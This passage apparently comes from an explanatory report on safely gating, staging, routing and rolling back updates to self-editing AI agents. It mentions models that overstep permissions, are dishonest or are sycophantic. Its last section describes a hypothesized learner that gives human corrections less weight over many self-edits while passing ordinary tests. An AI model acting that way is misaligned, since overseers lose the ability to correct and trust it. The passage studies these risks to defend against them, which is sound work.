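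The reports don't give the size of the gains or of the regressions, so nobody outside the company can apply the value formula to the decision. The delay is easier to estimate. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If that model has the same strengths, users waited some weeks for them and lost nothing permanently. However, the effect isn't limited to one launch, since OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

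Rejecting an update outright discards its gains along with its regressions. In principle, a model that oversteps its permissions could still be useful for writing if it had no tools to misuse, although dishonesty would be harder to contain. Developers have more ways to keep the gains from smaller updates.

### Splitting an update

The easiest way to lose fewer good edits is to test the parts of an update separately. Suppose an agent bundles five unrelated edits, each with a 10% chance of breaking a protected behavior, and the gate rejects the bundle if any edit does. The bundle passes only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A good edit gets through only if the other four break nothing protected, which happens 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so the gate discards about a third of the good edits. Testing each edit separately would discard none of them, apart from testing errors.

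To save compute, the gate can test the five edits as a bundle first and test them separately only if the bundle fails. That takes one test 59% of the time and six tests otherwise, or about three on average. After separate tests, the gate still has to test the surviving edits together, in case two of them remove safeguards that back each other up.

Splitting a bundle of edits works less well for measuring gains than for finding regressions, because an edit with half the effect needs about four times as many tasks to detect. A sensible compromise is to measure the gain on the whole bundle and test the parts only to find which one caused a regression. The gate should also count each part as a new candidate in its error budget, since each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

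An update can also be split by where it applies, as when the running example's agent keeps its old version for spreadsheets.

### Releasing in stages

Moser and colleagues list staged deployment among the measures that automatic gates need beside them. In a staged release, the candidate handles a small share of real work first, and the share grows as evidence comes in. The budget from conservative bandits shows how fast it can grow. If the incumbent solves a share μ of its tasks and the candidate solves at least a share *b*, the agent stays within the permitted shortfall *s* as long as

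candidate's share of the work ≤ *s* × μ / (μ − *b*)

With an incumbent that solves 70% of tasks and a permitted shortfall of 10%, the limits are:

| Candidate solves at least | Largest safe share of the work |
|---|---|
| 0% (nothing known) | 10% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 63% | 100% |

If the candidate's true success rate is 73%, a single check needs about 50 tasks to show that it solves at least 63%. Checking repeatedly takes more tasks, but an agent with 10,000 a week would have enough within a day. With a permitted shortfall of 1%, the candidate would start with 1% of the work and need about 400 tasks, which still wouldn't take long. Staging is therefore a quick way to guard against a large drop in average success. Proving that the candidate is better takes much longer, and Wu, Shariff and colleagues note that deciding when to stop such a trial is difficult when two options are close.

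Staging reduces rare harms only by limiting how many occur before anyone notices. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks a week, the candidate does something harmful in one task in 1,000, and it takes a week for anyone to notice. With a full release, about 10 tasks go wrong in that week. With a 5% share, the average is 0.5. But if staff would notice the first case and stop the candidate at once, one task goes wrong under either plan, and staging only postpones it. If even one case is unacceptable, a small share of real traffic is no substitute for tests in a simulated environment.

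The trial also has to measure the right thing, which OpenAI's user trial of its sycophantic model did not.

### Sending risky inputs to the old version

A developer who keeps both versions running can choose which one answers each input. If a system could predict negative flips, it could send only those inputs to the old version and keep nearly all of the new version's gains.

Sheng and Lu tested whether a model's output contains such a warning. Some signals use a single model, chiefly the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by how much less probability the old model assigns to the new model's answer than the new model does. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen other item, where 50% is no better than guessing.

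No signal was best across all tasks and updates. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple math. Comparing the versions helped more often on harder math and programming, but not for every update. Combining several comparison signals rarely beat the best single one. Difficulty alone didn't explain which items flipped. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, items the old model was unsure about were much more likely to flip, but on programming problems that link was weak and sometimes reversed.

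The results would also be worse in real use. Among MMLU-Pro questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence ranked flips correctly 82% to 85% of the time, but in real use nobody knows which questions those are. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

Sheng and Lu then simulated a fallback that sends the riskiest 10% of inputs to the old model. Sending a random 10% there would repair about 10% of the flips.

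| Update and test | Flips repaired using confidence | Flips repaired using a comparison signal | Change in accuracy with the comparison signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, grade-school math | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming (HumanEval) | 0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

The one clear gain was a net 3 of HumanEval's 164 problems. After its update, Gemma failed 17 problems it had previously solved. The fallback recovered 5 of them but lost 2 others that only the new model could solve. Sheng and Lu also picked the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who chooses signals in advance should expect a smaller gain.

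The losses occur because every input sent to the old version gives up a possible positive flip. In the running example, sending 100 random tasks to the old version repairs 5 and loses 8. If a signal picked 100 tasks that included 20 of the 50 negative flips and 12 of the 80 positive ones, the agent would gain 8 tasks. If the signal instead caught 40% of both kinds of flip, the agent would repair 20 tasks and lose 32, for a net loss of 12. So a signal that only detects disagreement between the versions is not enough.

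A comparison signal also has practical drawbacks, because it requires both models to process each input and needs internal probabilities that many commercial models don't expose. The study covers small models giving single answers, so it's weak evidence about large agents on long tasks. For now, routing by a known category such as spreadsheets looks more dependable than predicting individual flips.

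For actions that can't be undone, a system can run both versions and go ahead only if both would. Suppose all 200 safety items in the running example are situations where the agent should stop. The incumbent fails 4 and the candidate fails 5, but they share only 2 failures, so the pair would stop correctly in 198. The pair can't regress on these items, because it stops whenever the incumbent would. The drawbacks are extra computation and more needless refusals, which are tolerable if irreversible actions are rare.

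### Rolling back

Quick rollback after a bad update reduces *L* in the value formula. Suppose a bad update lowers performance by 2 points for the 20 weeks until something replaces it. If the developer notices and reverses it after one week, the average loss over those 20 weeks is 0.1 points. That is well below the break-even point of 0.57, so a loose gate with a reliable rollback would beat a strict gate without one. For mild and reversible harms, quick rollback is probably the improvement that takes the least effort.

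Operators can respond to a regression after an update only if they notice it. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a week and solves 70% of them, its success rate varies by about half a percentage point from week to week through chance alone. A 2-point drop stands out within a week, but confirming a half-point drop takes about ten weeks of data from before the update and ten from after. For many real tasks, it is also unclear whether the agent succeeded, which slows detection further.

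Rolling back the candidate in the running example would restore the 50 tasks it broke, but it would also break the 80 it fixed. That hardly matters on the first day, but after two months people may have stopped checking those 80. A late rollback should therefore go through the gate like any other update, unless the harm is serious enough that the old version is better whatever else it breaks.

For some updates, even a quick rollback can't undo all the damage. It can't restore a deleted database, and what the agent learned from the bad version may remain in its memory and skills. The developer can limit the second problem by saving the memory and skills along with the code and restoring them all together, but the agent then loses whatever it learned since the save.

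The hardest case is an update that makes the agent less responsive to correction. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, but gives the corrections less and less weight over many self-edits. Its visible behavior stays competent, so it passes ordinary tests and nobody sees a reason to roll it back. Past some point, they argue, more feedback may no longer make the agent responsive to correction again.

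The paper is mainly an argument, supported by a small synthetic study, and doesn't show that deployed agents do this. An agent that can't be taught can also still be replaced if its old weights and code are intact, but only if someone knows that it needs replacing. The paper proposes testing how strongly an agent responds to a batch of corrections before accepting an update, which would help reveal that need. A gate could give the incumbent and the candidate the same few corrections, then check both on related cases that the corrections didn't mention. If the candidate fixes only the exact examples while the incumbent also fixes the related ones, the gate should reject the candidate before it replaces the incumbent. The saved copies and the switch that restores them should stay outside the agent's control, like the protected set and the logs.
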